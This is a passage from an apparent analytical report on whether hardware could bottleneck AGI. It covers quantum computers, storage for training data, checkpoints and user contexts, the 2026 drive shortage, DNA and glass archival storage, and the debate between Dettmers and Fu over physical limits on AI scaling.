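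The evidence from Helios favours the slower growth, since a moderate number of extra qubits cuts errors twelvefold. But Dettmers was asking whether quantum computers would become powerful, and he admitted that it wasn't clear what quantum AI algorithms would look like, which is still true. A thousand perfect logical qubits would not train a language model, because no known algorithm gives them an advantage at that task. He also worried about feeding data to such a machine fast enough, especially images and video, and Hoefler and colleagues' figures support this concern.

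On present evidence, quantum computers won't relieve a shortage of training computation in the next decade or two. By the tenfold test, having ten times as many qubits today would not help AI training. A new algorithm could change this if it had a large speed-up, needed little input and gave a short answer that was useful for training. Researchers might find one more easily once they have large machines to experiment on. Nobody can rule out such a discovery, but better hardware doesn't guarantee it.

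### Designing materials for ordinary chips

Quantum computers might still help AI indirectly. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising uses, because these avoid the problems that rule out training. The description of a molecule is short, the calculation is enormous, and the answer may be a single number, such as the molecule's energy.

Better materials could make ordinary chips more efficient, for example by letting transistors work at lower voltages or reducing the energy lost in wires. Today's chip technology may have room to become about 200 times more efficient, and a new material might help engineers reach that limit sooner or exceed it. Quantum computers could also produce accurate data on molecules for AI models to learn from. Gundlach and colleagues note that quantum computers have an exponential advantage in learning from quantum experiments,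 though this may be useful only in subjects like physics and chemistry.

A simulation can suggest a material, but engineers then have to make it, build transistors from it and get them into mass production. Building a new chip factory alone takes four to five years. If Apollo works in 2029 and is used to find a useful material soon afterwards, the resulting chips would probably not reach data centres before the late 2030s.

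## What AI systems store, and whether storage is short

Storage is the third thing that AI might run short of, after arithmetic and data movement. Developers have to keep training data, copies of unfinished models, records of what their systems have done, and users' conversations. Nobody publishes a full inventory, but the size of the main items is fairly easy to estimate.

### Text and checkpoints

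Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text. At six bytes a word, including the space, that comes to:

$$5 \times 10^{14} \times 6 = 3 \times 10^{15}\text{ bytes}$$

This is 3 petabytes (PB), or 3,000 TB, which fits on a hundred 30 TB hard disks. The disks would cost about $122,000 at $1,216 each, the August 2026 price in Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. (Epoch AI also gives the 500 trillion as tokens, which would make it about 2 PB.) Epoch AI's high estimate, which includes private text, is six times as large. The largest training sets it knows of have 15 trillion tokens and fit on two of these disks.

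Training text is unlikely to exceed the available storage, because developers will run out of text first. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projects that the largest training sets will match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, so that a failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. It is much larger than the finished model because the training software keeps several numbers for each parameter. Typically these are the parameter itself in 2 bytes, a more precise copy in 4, and two running averages of past gradients in 4 bytes each, for a total of 14. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is 14 bytes per parameter. *GoCkpt* (2025) uses 16, and the checkpoints that the Korean company Lablup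 measured for *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) come to 12.7.

At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 14 TB, about half a disk. A developer who saved one every two hours for three months and kept them all would need 15 PB, or about 500 disks. In tests on post-training, *LayerCheck* (2026) needed up to 22.6 times less space than an earlier method by saving only the layers that had changed meaningfully.

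### Pictures, agents and users

Video takes up far more space than text. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of it, or more than 300,000 years. Epoch AI gives no size in bytes, but at 5 megabits a second, a plausible rate for high-definition streaming, the total is 6.25 exabytes (EB), or 6,250 PB. That is about 2,000 times as much as the text of the indexed web, and it would fill 208,000 disks costing about $250 million.

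A model doesn't need all that detail. Epoch AI's central guess is that future models will represent a second of video with about 22 tokens. At four bytes a token, the whole stock would take up less than 1 PB. Current methods are less compact. Chameleon-34B, a model that handles text and images, uses 1,024 tokens per image, and with that many tokens for each second, the video would take up 41 PB. A developer who kept only the tokens would also have to collect the original video again to encode it with a better method.

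Records of agents' work are small if they contain only text. An agent that wrote 80 tokens a second all year would produce about 10 GB. Screenshots take up much more space, and saving one of 500 kilobytes every ten seconds would add 1.6 TB a year.

The size of a saved conversation depends even more on its form. A novel-length context takes up half a megabyte as text but 42 GB as the key-value cache of Llama-3-70B. To save space, an operator can keep the text and recompute the cache when the user returns, but this takes extra computation and makes the user wait. The table takes its figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users from OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* and generously assumes that each user has one novel-length context.

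| What is stored | Assumption | Size | 30 TB disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known text training sets | 15 trillion tokens at 4 bytes | 60 TB | 2 |
| Text of the indexed web | 500 trillion words at 6 bytes | 3 PB | 100 |
| Three months of checkpoints | 1 trillion parameters, saved every 2 hours | 15 PB | 500 |
| A year's text from a million agents | 80 tokens/s each | 10 PB | 340 |
| Images on the internet | 10 trillion at 100 kilobytes | 1 EB | 33,000 |
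| Video on the internet | 10 trillion seconds at 5 megabits/s | 6.25 EB | 208,000 |
| Contexts of 800 million users, as text | 128,000 tokens each | 0.4 PB | 14 |
| The same contexts, as caches | 42 GB each | 34 EB | 1.1 million |

OpenAI says its data platform holds more than 600 PB, 200 times the text of the indexed web. Its staff use the platform to analyse the business, so most of the data is presumably records of how people use its products, not training data. The data would fit on 20,000 disks costing about $24 million. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, the company moved 600 PB from one cloud provider to another in two months, an average of more than 110 GB a second.

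### Waiting for the disks

Having room for the data doesn't guarantee that the data will arrive in time. Reading text for training is surprisingly undemanding, as Meta's largest model of 2024 shows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 16,384 H100s each did about 400 trillion useful operations a second. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and the model had 405 billion parameters, so the cluster got through:

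$$\frac{16{,}384 \times 4 \times 10^{14}}{6 \times 4.05 \times 10^{11}} \approx 2.7 \text{ million tokens/s}$$

At four bytes a token, that is 11 MB a second, slightly less than a 100-megabit-a-second home broadband line can carry. Yet Meta's storage system could sustain 2 TB a second and reach 7 TB a second for short periods. Meta needed the extra speed mainly for checkpoints, because thousands of chips save their data at once and saturate the storage.

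A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take 7 seconds to write at 2 TB a second. It would take more than three days at 50 MB a second, the speed *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports for slow network storage. The same guide describes a save that stopped training for about 770 seconds. A pause that long every two hours would waste about a tenth of the cluster's time.

Developers pay for fast flash drives even when slow disks have plenty of room, because idle chips soon cost more than disks. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, an assumed but fairly ordinary price, a cluster the size of Meta's costs about $49,000 an hour. Two and a half hours of idle time would then cost as much as the hundred disks that could hold the text of the web.

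How often to save is a compromise. Frequent checkpoints interrupt training, while rare ones mean that more work is lost when something fails. If a save takes $\delta$ seconds, the time between saves is $T$ and the average time between failures is $M$, the share of training time lost is roughly:

$$\frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } T = \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

Lablup measured these quantities on a cluster of 504 B200s, of which 480 at a time trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. In the main phase, a save took about 18 seconds and training stopped abnormally every 56 hours on average. The best interval between saves was therefore 45 minutes, which would have lost 1.3% of training time. The team saved every 2 hours and 13 minutes, and lost 2.2%. Storage ten times as fast would have reduced the smallest possible loss from 1.3% to 0.4%, so storage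 speed was hardly a bottleneck.

Larger clusters fail more often, so storage speed matters more for them. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every 30 minutes. If a save still took 18 seconds, the cluster would lose at least 14% of its time, and storage ten times as fast would cut that minimum to 4.5%. Restarting would be an even bigger problem. Solar Open took 33 minutes on average to reload its checkpoint and data, so at that speed the larger cluster would usually fail again before it finished restarting.

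Software can remove much of this delay. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a system that keeps several recent checkpoints in its machines' ordinary memory, so they can be reloaded almost instantly. Other systems copy the checkpoint to ordinary memory and write it to disk while training continues. Faster disks alone may help little, since Solar Open's reloads used only about a fifth of the storage system's maximum reading speed.

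### Whether storage has delayed a model

The clearest measured delay also comes from Solar Open, where starting a run on 60 machines took more than 8 hours, although tests on two to four machines had shown no problem. The 60 machines made so many small, scattered reads that they overwhelmed the part of the storage system that tracks files. Engineers divided the data so that each process read its own files, and changed how the storage system read ahead and deleted files, which cut the start time to less than 8 minutes. The storage system was never more than 43% full during the 55 days that Lablup studied.

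*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters. Its early runs were unstable and often restarted, largely because the data sat on hard disks that other users of the supercomputer were also reading. The team moved the data, only 63 TB, to flash and sent the checkpoints to hard disks. Training speed then became much steadier, though a faulty Nvidia driver had also contributed to the earlier problems. After that, communication between chips became the main bottleneck. The disk problem came back with a smaller model because it processed text faster.

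Storage clearly slowed both teams down, but neither was short of space, and neither says that storage delayed the model's release. No developer seems to have said publicly that a lack of storage capacity delayed a model. Failed drives are a minor problem too. Flash drives caused three of the 419 unexpected interruptions Meta had in 54 days of training Llama 3.

### Flash and hard disks in 2026

Storage has nevertheless become scarce and expensive. According to Tom's Hardware, a 30 TB flash drive for data centres cost $22,600 in August 2026, 6.5 times as much as a year earlier. A hard disk of the same size had risen from $495 to $1,216. These figures come from VDURA, which sells systems combining flash with hard disks and so benefits when flash alone looks expensive. VDURA has also revised one of its earlier prices from $10,950 to $17,500. Other sources report smaller increases. Sozinov reports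 in *SSD prices explode by 303 % in a year* that contract prices for some flash drives roughly quadrupled in that time. Shanklin (2026) says in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* that prices for both kinds of drive have doubled.

Seagate and Western Digital, the two largest makers of hard disks, have told investors that their output of data centre disks is sold out through 2027. Buyers without a long-term contract have to pay the open-market price. Some AI companies are buying flash drives because they don't want to wait more than two years for hard disks, according to a DigiTimes report described in Kundu's *Data centers are now hoarding SSDs as hard drive supplies dry up*. This spreads the shortage to flash drives.

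Makers have reason not to expand quickly, because several lost money when prices collapsed in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Causing a Memory Shortage*. The article cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that total storage shipments will grow 19% a year over the next four years, up from an average of 14% over the past ten.

That is far slower than the growth of computing, but training data and checkpoints don't need to grow as fast. By the Chinchilla rule, a training run with four times the computation uses only twice the text and twice the parameters. The checkpoint of the 41-trillion-parameter model forecast for 2030 would take up 574 TB, or 20 disks.

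Drives are also a small part of the cost of AI hardware. Meta's storage for Llama 3 held 240 PB on flash, which would cost about $180 million at the August 2026 price, compared with up to $50 billion for a gigawatt of computing capacity. A large developer can afford that much flash even if prices double again, and suppliers serve their largest customers first. In IT Brew's *What an IT pro can do during the storage supply apocalypse* (2026), an analyst at IDC says everyone else "has to fall in line". The shortage is therefore more likely to delay a university or a small company than the developers closest to AGI.

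### Systems that remember for years

All these estimates are for models that stop learning when training ends. An AGI might have to learn continually and remember years of experience, and could then need far more storage.

A single system still needs only a modest amount of storage. A camera recording at 5 megabits a second produces about 20 TB a year, enough to fill two-thirds of a disk. Eighty years of video would fill 53 disks. The 100 to 1,000 TB estimated earlier for the brain's synapses would fit on 4 to 34 disks. A million robots that kept all their video would need about 660,000 new disks a year, costing $800 million, but they could discard most of it, as people forget most of what they see.

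Storing a separate model for each user would be much harder. Suppose an assistant with a trillion one-byte parameters learned from each of 800 million users by changing its parameters, and the operator kept a full copy for every user. The copies would take up 800 EB and fill 27 million disks. The disks would cost over $32 billion, and the main suppliers have no spare output. If learning changed only 1% of the parameters for each user, the changes alone would take up 8 EB, about as much as the internet's video.

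Even then, storage might not be the first limit. If every user had a full personal copy of the model, a chip would have to read a different set of parameters for each one, and the operator would lose the 281-fold saving that a B200 gets from serving many users together.

A system could instead leave its parameters unchanged and look up what it needs in a large library. Ma and Patterson suggest storing the library in high-bandwidth flash, which could hold billions of web documents or lines of code close to the processor. Because rewriting wears flash out, they limit the idea to libraries that change slowly. A system that constantly revised what it had stored would have to keep the changing part in ordinary memory, which costs more and is also scarce.

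## Whether DNA could store the data

DNA storage keeps data in artificial strands of DNA, the molecule that carries genes. It is so compact that the 3 PB of text on the indexed web would fit in about 14 milligrams of DNA, less than the weight of a grain of rice. But writing that much would cost about $210 billion at the lowest published estimate, and retrieving any of it would take hours. DNA might make a good archive one day, but it can't replace the disks and memory that AI systems work from.

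(Computing with DNA is a separate idea, in which reactions between strands carry out a calculation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers create DNA computer that performs 100-bit calculations without electricity* describes an example from Maynooth University. Progress there doesn't make DNA any better at storing files.)

### Turning a file into strands

A strand of DNA is a chain of units called bases, which come in four kinds: A, C, G and T. The simplest code gives each base two bits, with A for 00, C for 01, G for 10 and T for 11. A capital A in a text file is 01000001, which becomes CAAC.

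With this code, a long row of zeros becomes a long row of As, and machines make more mistakes when a base repeats. SNIA's *DNA Data Storage Technology Review* (2025), a white paper from a storage industry association, describes a code that avoids repeats. Software converts the data to base-3 digits and uses each digit to choose one of the three DNA bases that differ from the previous one. Each base therefore carries only $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits instead of 2.

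Strands also have to be short. Chemists build them one base at a time, and each addition works a little more than 99.5% of the time. At exactly 99.5%, the share of 300-base strands with no failed addition is:

$$0.995^{300} \approx 0.22$$

Chemical methods therefore usually stop below 300 bases. In an example from SNIA, a 300-base strand uses 40 bases for labels that identify its file and 20 for its position in the file. The other 240 hold 60 bytes of data. At that rate, storing 3 PB would take 50 trillion different strands.

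Synthesis, the step that builds the strands, gets about 1% of bases wrong. Sequencing, the step that reads them, gets 0.1% to 6% wrong, depending on the method. Some strands disappear. When George Church and colleagues stored 0.65 MB in 2012, they used no error-correcting code and recovered only part of it, according to *High capacity DNA data storage with variable-length Oligonucleotides using repeat accumulate code*. A year later, Nick Goldman and colleagues added error correction and recovered all of their 0.75 MB.

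Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski found a more efficient method in 2017, which *Carbon-based archiving* explains. Their software cuts a file into blocks and combines randomly chosen blocks by writing a 1 wherever the bits differ. For example, 1010 and 0110 combine into 1100, and anyone who has 1100 and 1010 can work out 0110. The software can make almost unlimited combinations, so it throws away any that would give a strand with repeated bases. Recovering the file takes only slightly more combinations than there were blocks, and it doesn't matter which ones survive. Erlich and Zielinski stored 1.57 bits per base, 24% more than the next best method at the time, according to *Leveraging nature to advance data storage*.

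Their experiment is also the source of the well-known figure of 215 PB per gram, which *Study on DNA Storage Encoding Based IAOA under Innovation Constraints* repeats. The theoretical maximum is about 2,000 times higher. Since $6 \times 10^{23}$ bases weigh about 330 grams, one gram at 2 bits per base could hold:

$$\frac{6 \times 10^{23}}{330} \times \frac{2}{8} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{20} \text{ bytes}$$

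*Computational Frameworks, System-Level Platforms, and Emerging Trends in DNA Data Storage* puts the maximum capacity of a gram of DNA at about 455 EB. Not all of that capacity is usable, because a single copy of each strand would be easy to lose. Storing 215 PB per gram at 1.57 bits per base leaves room for about 1,700 copies of each strand.

### Ten hours or more for each strand

Adding one base to a DNA strand takes 4 to 10 minutes with the usual chemistry, according to *Directed assembly of single-stranded DNA fragments for data storage*. A strand of 150 bases therefore takes 10 to 25 hours. The only way to write data quickly is to grow many different strands at once on a chip, each at its own site.

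SNIA puts the typical speed of writing data to DNA at 100 MB a day. At that speed, one machine would need 82,000 years to write 3 PB, while a single tape drive running at 400 MB a second would need 87 days. Larger chips write more data at a time. In 2022, Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, said it had developed a chip with about 100 million sites that writes 1 GB per run.

AtlasBase, apparently the company previously called Atlas Data Storage, has announced the largest chip so far. Udinmwen reports that the chip has 5.6 billion sites, but the company hasn't said how fast it writes. If each site made one 150-base strand holding 110 bits, a run would write 77 GB. With the usual chemistry that is 1 to 2 MB a second, so a single chip would take between 1.5 and 3.7 years to fill one of the company's 100 TB capsules. But a few hundred such chips would keep up with a tape drive, so mass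 production might solve the speed problem.

The company's earlier claims are harder to check. Atlas Data Storage's *Next Generation, Permanent DNA-based data storage for the AI Age* (2026) promises hundreds of gigabytes "in a single synthesis cycle". The chip pictured in Embedded Computing Design has 128 million sites. Writing even 100 GB on it would require about 800 bytes per site, far more than a strand can hold, so the claim presumably refers to many chips working together. In the same announcement, Atlas's chief operating officer says that writing needs to become faster by "several orders of magnitude" before DNA storage is viable.

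Enzymes could build DNA strands in water, without the flammable solvents that the usual chemistry needs, and might make longer strands possible, but this method is at a much earlier stage. Harvard SEAS's *Making DNA on a Semiconductor Chip* reports a record of 64 different sequences written in parallel. When the researchers packed the sites more closely, molecules drifted from one site to its neighbours, according to CORDIS's *Synthesising DNA on a chip using water*. One of the lead researchers said the limit came from the chemistry, not the silicon, so a bigger chip alone wouldn't help.

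### What 3 petabytes would cost

Erlich and Zielinski reportedly spent about $7,000 synthesizing DNA to store 2 MB, or $3,500 per MB. At that price, writing 3 PB would cost over $10 trillion.

Recent estimates are lower but vary widely. *DNA diamond formulates a decomposable composite letter constellation model* assumes $0.05 per 100 bases, which at 1.57 bits per base comes to about $2,500 per MB. *Large‐Scale Distribution of Physical Data Using DNA‐of‐Things Technology in Newspaper Printing* puts the price of synthesis on chips at a fifth of that, or about $500 per MB. The lowest estimate, from *Directed assembly*, is $70 million per TB, or $70 per MB.

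| Medium and price | Per MB | Writing 3 PB |
|---|---|---|
| DNA, 2017 experiment | $3,500 | $10.5 trillion |
| DNA, at $0.05 per 100 bases | $2,500 | $7.6 trillion |
| DNA, at $0.01 per 100 bases | $500 | $1.5 trillion |
| DNA, lowest estimate | $70 | $210 billion |
| Hard disks, August 2026 | $0.00004 | $122,000 |
| Tape | $0.000016 | $48,000 |

The $70 figure is an estimate, and nobody offers to write data at that price. Even the estimated price would have to fall by a factor of about 1.7 million to match hard disks at their inflated 2026 prices, and by 4.4 million to match tape.

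Only the first copy is this expensive. Enzymes can duplicate finished DNA billions of times for less than a dollar, so DNA is cheapest when many people want the same data. The newspaper study, for example, suggests mixing it into printing ink. AI developers keep writing new checkpoints and records, so they would mostly be paying for first copies.

Several groups are trying to avoid building each strand from scratch. One approach joins ready-made blocks of DNA, which *Cost‐Effective DNA Storage System with DNA Movable Type* compares to a printer's reusable letters. For example, a machine with 1,000 kinds of block, 100 for each of ten positions, could make $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ different strands, so each strand could store 66 bits. Making a strand would take only ten joins, but it would hold fewer bits per base than one built base by base.

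Another approach is to add chemical marks to finished strands. Mayer, McInroy and colleagues (2016) showed in *An Epigenetics‐Inspired DNA‐Based Data Storage System* that chemical reactions could change one of the four bases and so reveal a second layer of data in the same strand. In 2024 a group that included researchers at Peking University used such marks to write about 275,000 bits, or only 34 kilobytes, 350 bits at a time. This method avoids the slow cycle of adding bases, but nobody has yet shown that it is cheap on a large scale.

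### Keeping the strands and finding a file

Water does the most damage to stored DNA, so archivists dry the strands and seal them away from air, for example in steel capsules or tiny glass beads. By one estimate, half of a set of 150-base strands would be intact after 38,000 years under particular conditions, and the data could last longer if there were many copies of each strand. But researchers get most such figures by briefly heating samples and extrapolating to room temperature. Biomemory, a French DNA storage company, claims only 50 to 150 years for its containers, according to Blocks and Files' *French DNA coming to a datacenter near you soon* (2026).

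The next difficulty is finding one file in a tube of mixed strands. In 2018, Lee Organick and colleagues stored over 200 MB of data in 35 files and could retrieve each file separately without errors. Methods of this kind give all the strands of a file the same labels at their ends. To retrieve the file, a technician adds short pieces of DNA that stick to those labels and an enzyme that copies the strands they stick to. The number of copies can double in each copying cycle, so 20 cycles can produce up to about a million copies of each strand in the chosen file, and nearly everything the sequencer then reads belongs to that file.

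The copying adds one to two hours. It also leaves a sample that is mostly one file, and returning it to the archive would make the other files harder to find. Another method copies the file into RNA, a related molecule that is easy to separate from the DNA. The original DNA can then go back into the archive, but the process takes up to eight hours. In 2025 researchers in China attached DNA to a plastic tape printed with barcodes, so a machine can wind to the right file and treat only that part of the tape.

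Preparing the sample for sequencing takes at least another six hours, according to *Electric field–guided random-access DNA data storage*. SNIA calculates that the fastest machine from Illumina, the leading maker of sequencers, could then read at most 312 GB at a time, if it reads each strand ten times to catch errors. Even if the sequencing itself took no time, six hours of preparation for every 312 GB would limit the speed to at most 14 MB a second. AtlasBase claims retrieval in minutes, which can hardly include all of these steps.

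Reading data from DNA is much cheaper than writing it but still expensive. At the sequencing price in the *DNA diamond* paper, reading 3 PB with ten reads per strand would cost about $1.8 billion. So even if synthesis were free, DNA wouldn't be competitive for data that people use often.

Technicians still do much of this work by hand or move samples between machines. Takahashi, Nguyen and colleagues built a device that encoded, wrote, stored and read data without a technician (*Demonstration of End-to-End Automation of DNA Data Storage*, 2019). It handled five bytes, enough for one short word.

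### What companies offer

Catalog Technologies, founded in Boston in 2016, was one of the best-known companies in the field. In 2018 it unveiled a prototype that printed ready-made pieces of DNA like ink, and in 2022 it announced a partnership with the disk maker Seagate. In March 2026 Biomemory announced that it had bought the key assets of Catalog, which after ten years of work had apparently not become a business that could continue on its own.

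Biomemory said at the time that it would be the first company to put DNA storage into data centres, in the second half of 2026. But in October it launched DNA Shield, a service in which customers choose and encrypt a few important records, and Biomemory writes them in DNA and keeps them offline. The company is looking for a small number of early customers and hasn't announced a price, a capacity or a date for wider release, according to EconoTimes' *Biomemory Opens DNA Shield Early Access for Offline Data Custody* (2026). Its earlier product was a card that held one kilobyte of text.

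Mitchell (2026), in *Biomemory launches DNA Shield for offline data protection*, lists cryptographic keys among the service's intended uses and says it isn't meant for routine access. Both make sense at the current price of $500 per MB, since a one-kilobyte key costs about 50 cents to synthesize and its owner may need it only after a disaster.

Atlas announced its first product, Eon 100, in December 2025. It stores dried DNA in steel capsules 1.8 cm tall and holds 60 PB per litre, which would be 1,000 times as dense as tape, according to Live Science's *This new DNA storage system can fit 10 billion songs*. AtlasBase's newer capsules are available only to selected early customers. The company plans to raise their capacity from 100 TB to 50 PB each, but hasn't announced the cost of the accompanying equipment.

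### DNA, tape and glass

The case for DNA is strongest for data that people want to keep for a very long time. Hard disks last 3 to 10 years and tape about 30, according to *Optimizing fountain codes for DNA data storage*, so owners have to keep copying their data to new disks or tapes. SNIA says some large archives have to begin the next round of copying almost as soon as they finish the last. Sealed DNA doesn't need electricity or repeated copying. Medicine will always need machines that read DNA, so a DNA archive, unlike floppy disks, is unlikely to outlive the equipment for reading it. Atlas also argues that companies want to keep more data because AI may make it valuable later.

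Whether DNA would save energy is less clear. Like DNA, a tape on a shelf uses no electricity, and writing and reading DNA may take more energy and materials than storage in DNA saves.

The financial argument for DNA is weaker still. Keeping 3 PB on a hundred hard disks for a thousand years, and replacing the disks every five years, would cost about $24 million at August 2026 prices, before electricity and labour. Writing the same data in DNA would cost almost 9,000 times as much at the lowest estimate, all of it paid at the start. *Microsoft's Archival Storage Research* (2024) argues that this is a problem for any long-lived medium. Most data lose their value quickly, so companies spend little on archives, and makers of archival media never sell enough to bring prices down. In 2016 tape brought in $0.65 billion, compared with $26.8 billion for hard disks and $38.7 billion for flash.

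Glass has the same commercial problem but fewer technical ones. Microsoft's Project Silica uses very short laser pulses to make marks in hundreds of layers inside a glass plate, and a microscope reads them. In 2026 its researchers reported storing 4.8 TB in a plate 12 cm square and 2 mm thick. Each laser beam wrote 3.2 MB a second, and ageing tests suggested the data would last more than 10,000 years.

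The table compares the five media. The densities for flash and hard disks assume 30 TB drives of standard size, and the density for tape follows from Atlas's claim.

| Medium | TB per litre | Writing speed | Delay before the first byte | Price per TB | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | about 300 | 1,000 MB/s | under a millisecond | $750 | several years |
| Hard disk | about 80 | 300 MB/s | tens of milliseconds | $41 | 3–10 years |
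| Tape | about 60 | 400 MB/s | seconds to minutes | $16 | about 30 years |
| Glass (Silica) | about 170 | 3.2 MB/s per beam | minutes to hours | not on sale | over 10,000 years |
| DNA | 60,000 | about 0.001 MB/s | hours | $70 million or more | decades to thousands of years |

DNA is far ahead on density, but few owners of data lack the physical space to store it. For an archive meant to last centuries, glass looks closer to practical, because glass systems already write data about 3,000 times as fast as a typical DNA system, and reading the data requires no chemistry.

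### Which AI data could go into DNA

DNA is too slow to hold data that an accelerator is working on. The 400 GB model in the earlier example would take two sequencing runs to read, while two Rubin chips read it from their own memory in 9 milliseconds. A system that kept its key-value cache in DNA would have to synthesize new strands for every token.

DNA is also unsuitable for storing checkpoints. Writing a single 14 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would cost about $1 billion at the lowest estimate, and developers save one every few hours in case they need it the same day.

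Reading Llama 3's 60 TB of training text from DNA once would cost about $37 million, although a few sequencers could in principle supply the 11 MB a second that Meta's cluster needed. The developer would then copy the text onto two hard disks and use those instead of sequencing the DNA again.

The remaining use for DNA is archiving. If DNA storage became a million times cheaper, a developer might use it for old training sets, finished models or records that regulators require it to keep. This would free some disks for other work, which would help while disk makers are sold out. But AI developers aren't short of archive space, and having ten times as much would not bring AGI closer.

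## The argument that physics rules out AGI, and the replies

Most complaints about hardware concern its price or how soon there will be enough of it. Tim Dettmers claims more than that. He is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, and much of his work is about running language models with coarser numbers. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay of December 2025, Dettmers argues that digital computers have nearly reached their physical limits and that optimists ignore this. His argument has four main premises:

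1. Computation is physical, and moving data costs more the further it has to travel.
2. Steady progress takes exponentially growing resources.
3. GPUs stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018, apart from a few features that makers could add only once.
4. Developers have one or perhaps two years of scaling left.

Dettmers also defines AGI strictly, requiring it to do physical work, which he calls the largest part of the economy. A system that did all intellectual work but couldn't fold a shirt would be AGI by Epoch AI's definition but not by his. He expects little from robots, because training data from the physical world is expensive to collect and factories already have specialized machines. Neither reason has to do with the speed of chips. He also says that most of the problems robots haven't solved, such as stitching sleeves to a T-shirt, aren't worth much money. That may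 explain why nobody builds a robot to do such work, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

### From costly data to a ceiling

In Dettmers's account, a processor brings in information from elsewhere and combines it with what is already nearby. Smaller transistors help much more with the combining than with the fetching. His example is the cache, the small memory on the processor chip. Its several levels all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have to travel further to reach them. He says engineers could easily build a chip that does 10 exaflops, 200 times Rubin's peak speed, but no memory could supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

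This is the memory wall again, and it is a real constraint. Dettmers says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. That is too steep at least for energy, because the energy needed to charge a wire grows in proportion to its length. He also calls the Transformer "close to physically optimal" because it combines and fetches data in the simplest ways, but he doesn't measure how close it is. Designers have found large savings without giving up the Transformer, for example by shrinking the key-value cache.

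Dettmers thinks human intelligence has already hit a physical limit. He says a primate's calorie intake predicts its number of neurons with 99% accuracy, and that a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to supply her own brain and her baby's if human brains were larger. But a brain is limited to 20 watts because a body has to feed it. The data centre at New Carlisle can draw 1.2 GW, as much as 60 million brains, so the limit on brains is weak evidence about the limit on computers.

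The premise about exponential resources is more plausible. Dettmers points to physics, where experiments now cost billions and mostly rule out theories, and new ideas tend to refine old ones. AI seems to follow a similar pattern. In the equation that Ho, Denain and colleagues use, capability grows with the logarithm of computation. If ten times the computation brings one step of progress, five steps take 100,000 times as much. But capability has no upper limit in this equation, so AGI is out of reach only if it needs more computation than anyone can ever pay for. Dettmers doesn't estimate how much it needs, so he can't show that AGI is out of reach.

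He also says the small developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai have reached the level of the best models with far fewer resources, and warns that expensive hardware will become a liability if software improves faster than scaling does. If he's right about this, hardware isn't the bottleneck, which weakens his own argument.

### Whether GPUs stopped improving in 2018

Dettmers attributes the gains since 2018 to a series of one-off features, including circuits specialized for multiplying tables of numbers, high-bandwidth memory, and the switch to 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. He thinks there are no more such features to add.

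Comparing chips in the same number format removes the effect of coarser numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, the V100 did about $10^{14}$ operations a second, the H100 does about $10^{15}$, and Rubin does about $4 \times 10^{15}$. The V100 cost around $10,000, so if performance per cost had not improved since then, a Rubin chip would cost $400,000. Jensen Huang puts the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, which would buy only 125,000 chips at that price, even with nothing spent on buildings. Each chip would then have 8 kilowatts. An H100 needs up to 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. Rubin uses more, but probably not five times as much, so a gigawatt should run more than 125,000 chips, and performance per cost has almost certainly improved. Rubin also reads its memory more than six times as fast as the H100.

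Dettmers has a better case about future gains, since coarser numbers and smaller transistors can bring little further improvement. But he concedes that high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging can still improve, and ordinary chips are still far from their estimated limit of energy efficiency. Developers are also still adopting 4-bit numbers, the last feature on his list. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V4's published parameters use 4-bit numbers for the experts but still use 8-bit numbers for the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones.

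### Getting more from existing chips

Dan Fu, an assistant professor at UC San Diego who also leads work on kernels (the programs that run directly on accelerators) at the AI cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers in a post called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI published a summary of the post, *Research POV* (2025), a week after Dettmers's essay. Fu argues that developers underuse their chips. Training runs like those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20% utilization, and inference often reaches less than 10%. He thinks designing software and hardware together would bring the next tenfold gain in performance. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would give a fivefold gain, and training in 4-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic could double that.

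The figure of 20% is right for at least one model. Nesov, a forum commenter, derived it from Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Behemoth, which was trained on 32,000 H100s. Each chip did 390 trillion operations a second, about a fifth of its peak in 8-bit arithmetic. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 16-bit arithmetic, its H100s each did about 400 trillion operations a second. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubled the theoretical peak, but the chips did no more operations a second than before. The models differ in other ways too, but lower precision clearly doesn't guarantee the full speedup.

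Higher utilization is also a one-time gain. Raising it from 20% to 40% would equal six months of growth at 4× a year, and raising it to 100% would equal only 14 months. In inference, much of the idle time is spent waiting for memory, and better software can shorten that wait but not eliminate it.

Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. The models of late 2025 were trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 chips of the latest generation had hardly begun to affect results. Training Behemoth took about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. At the same 20% utilization, 100,000 B200s using 8-bit arithmetic would do about $8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 100 days, 16 times as much.

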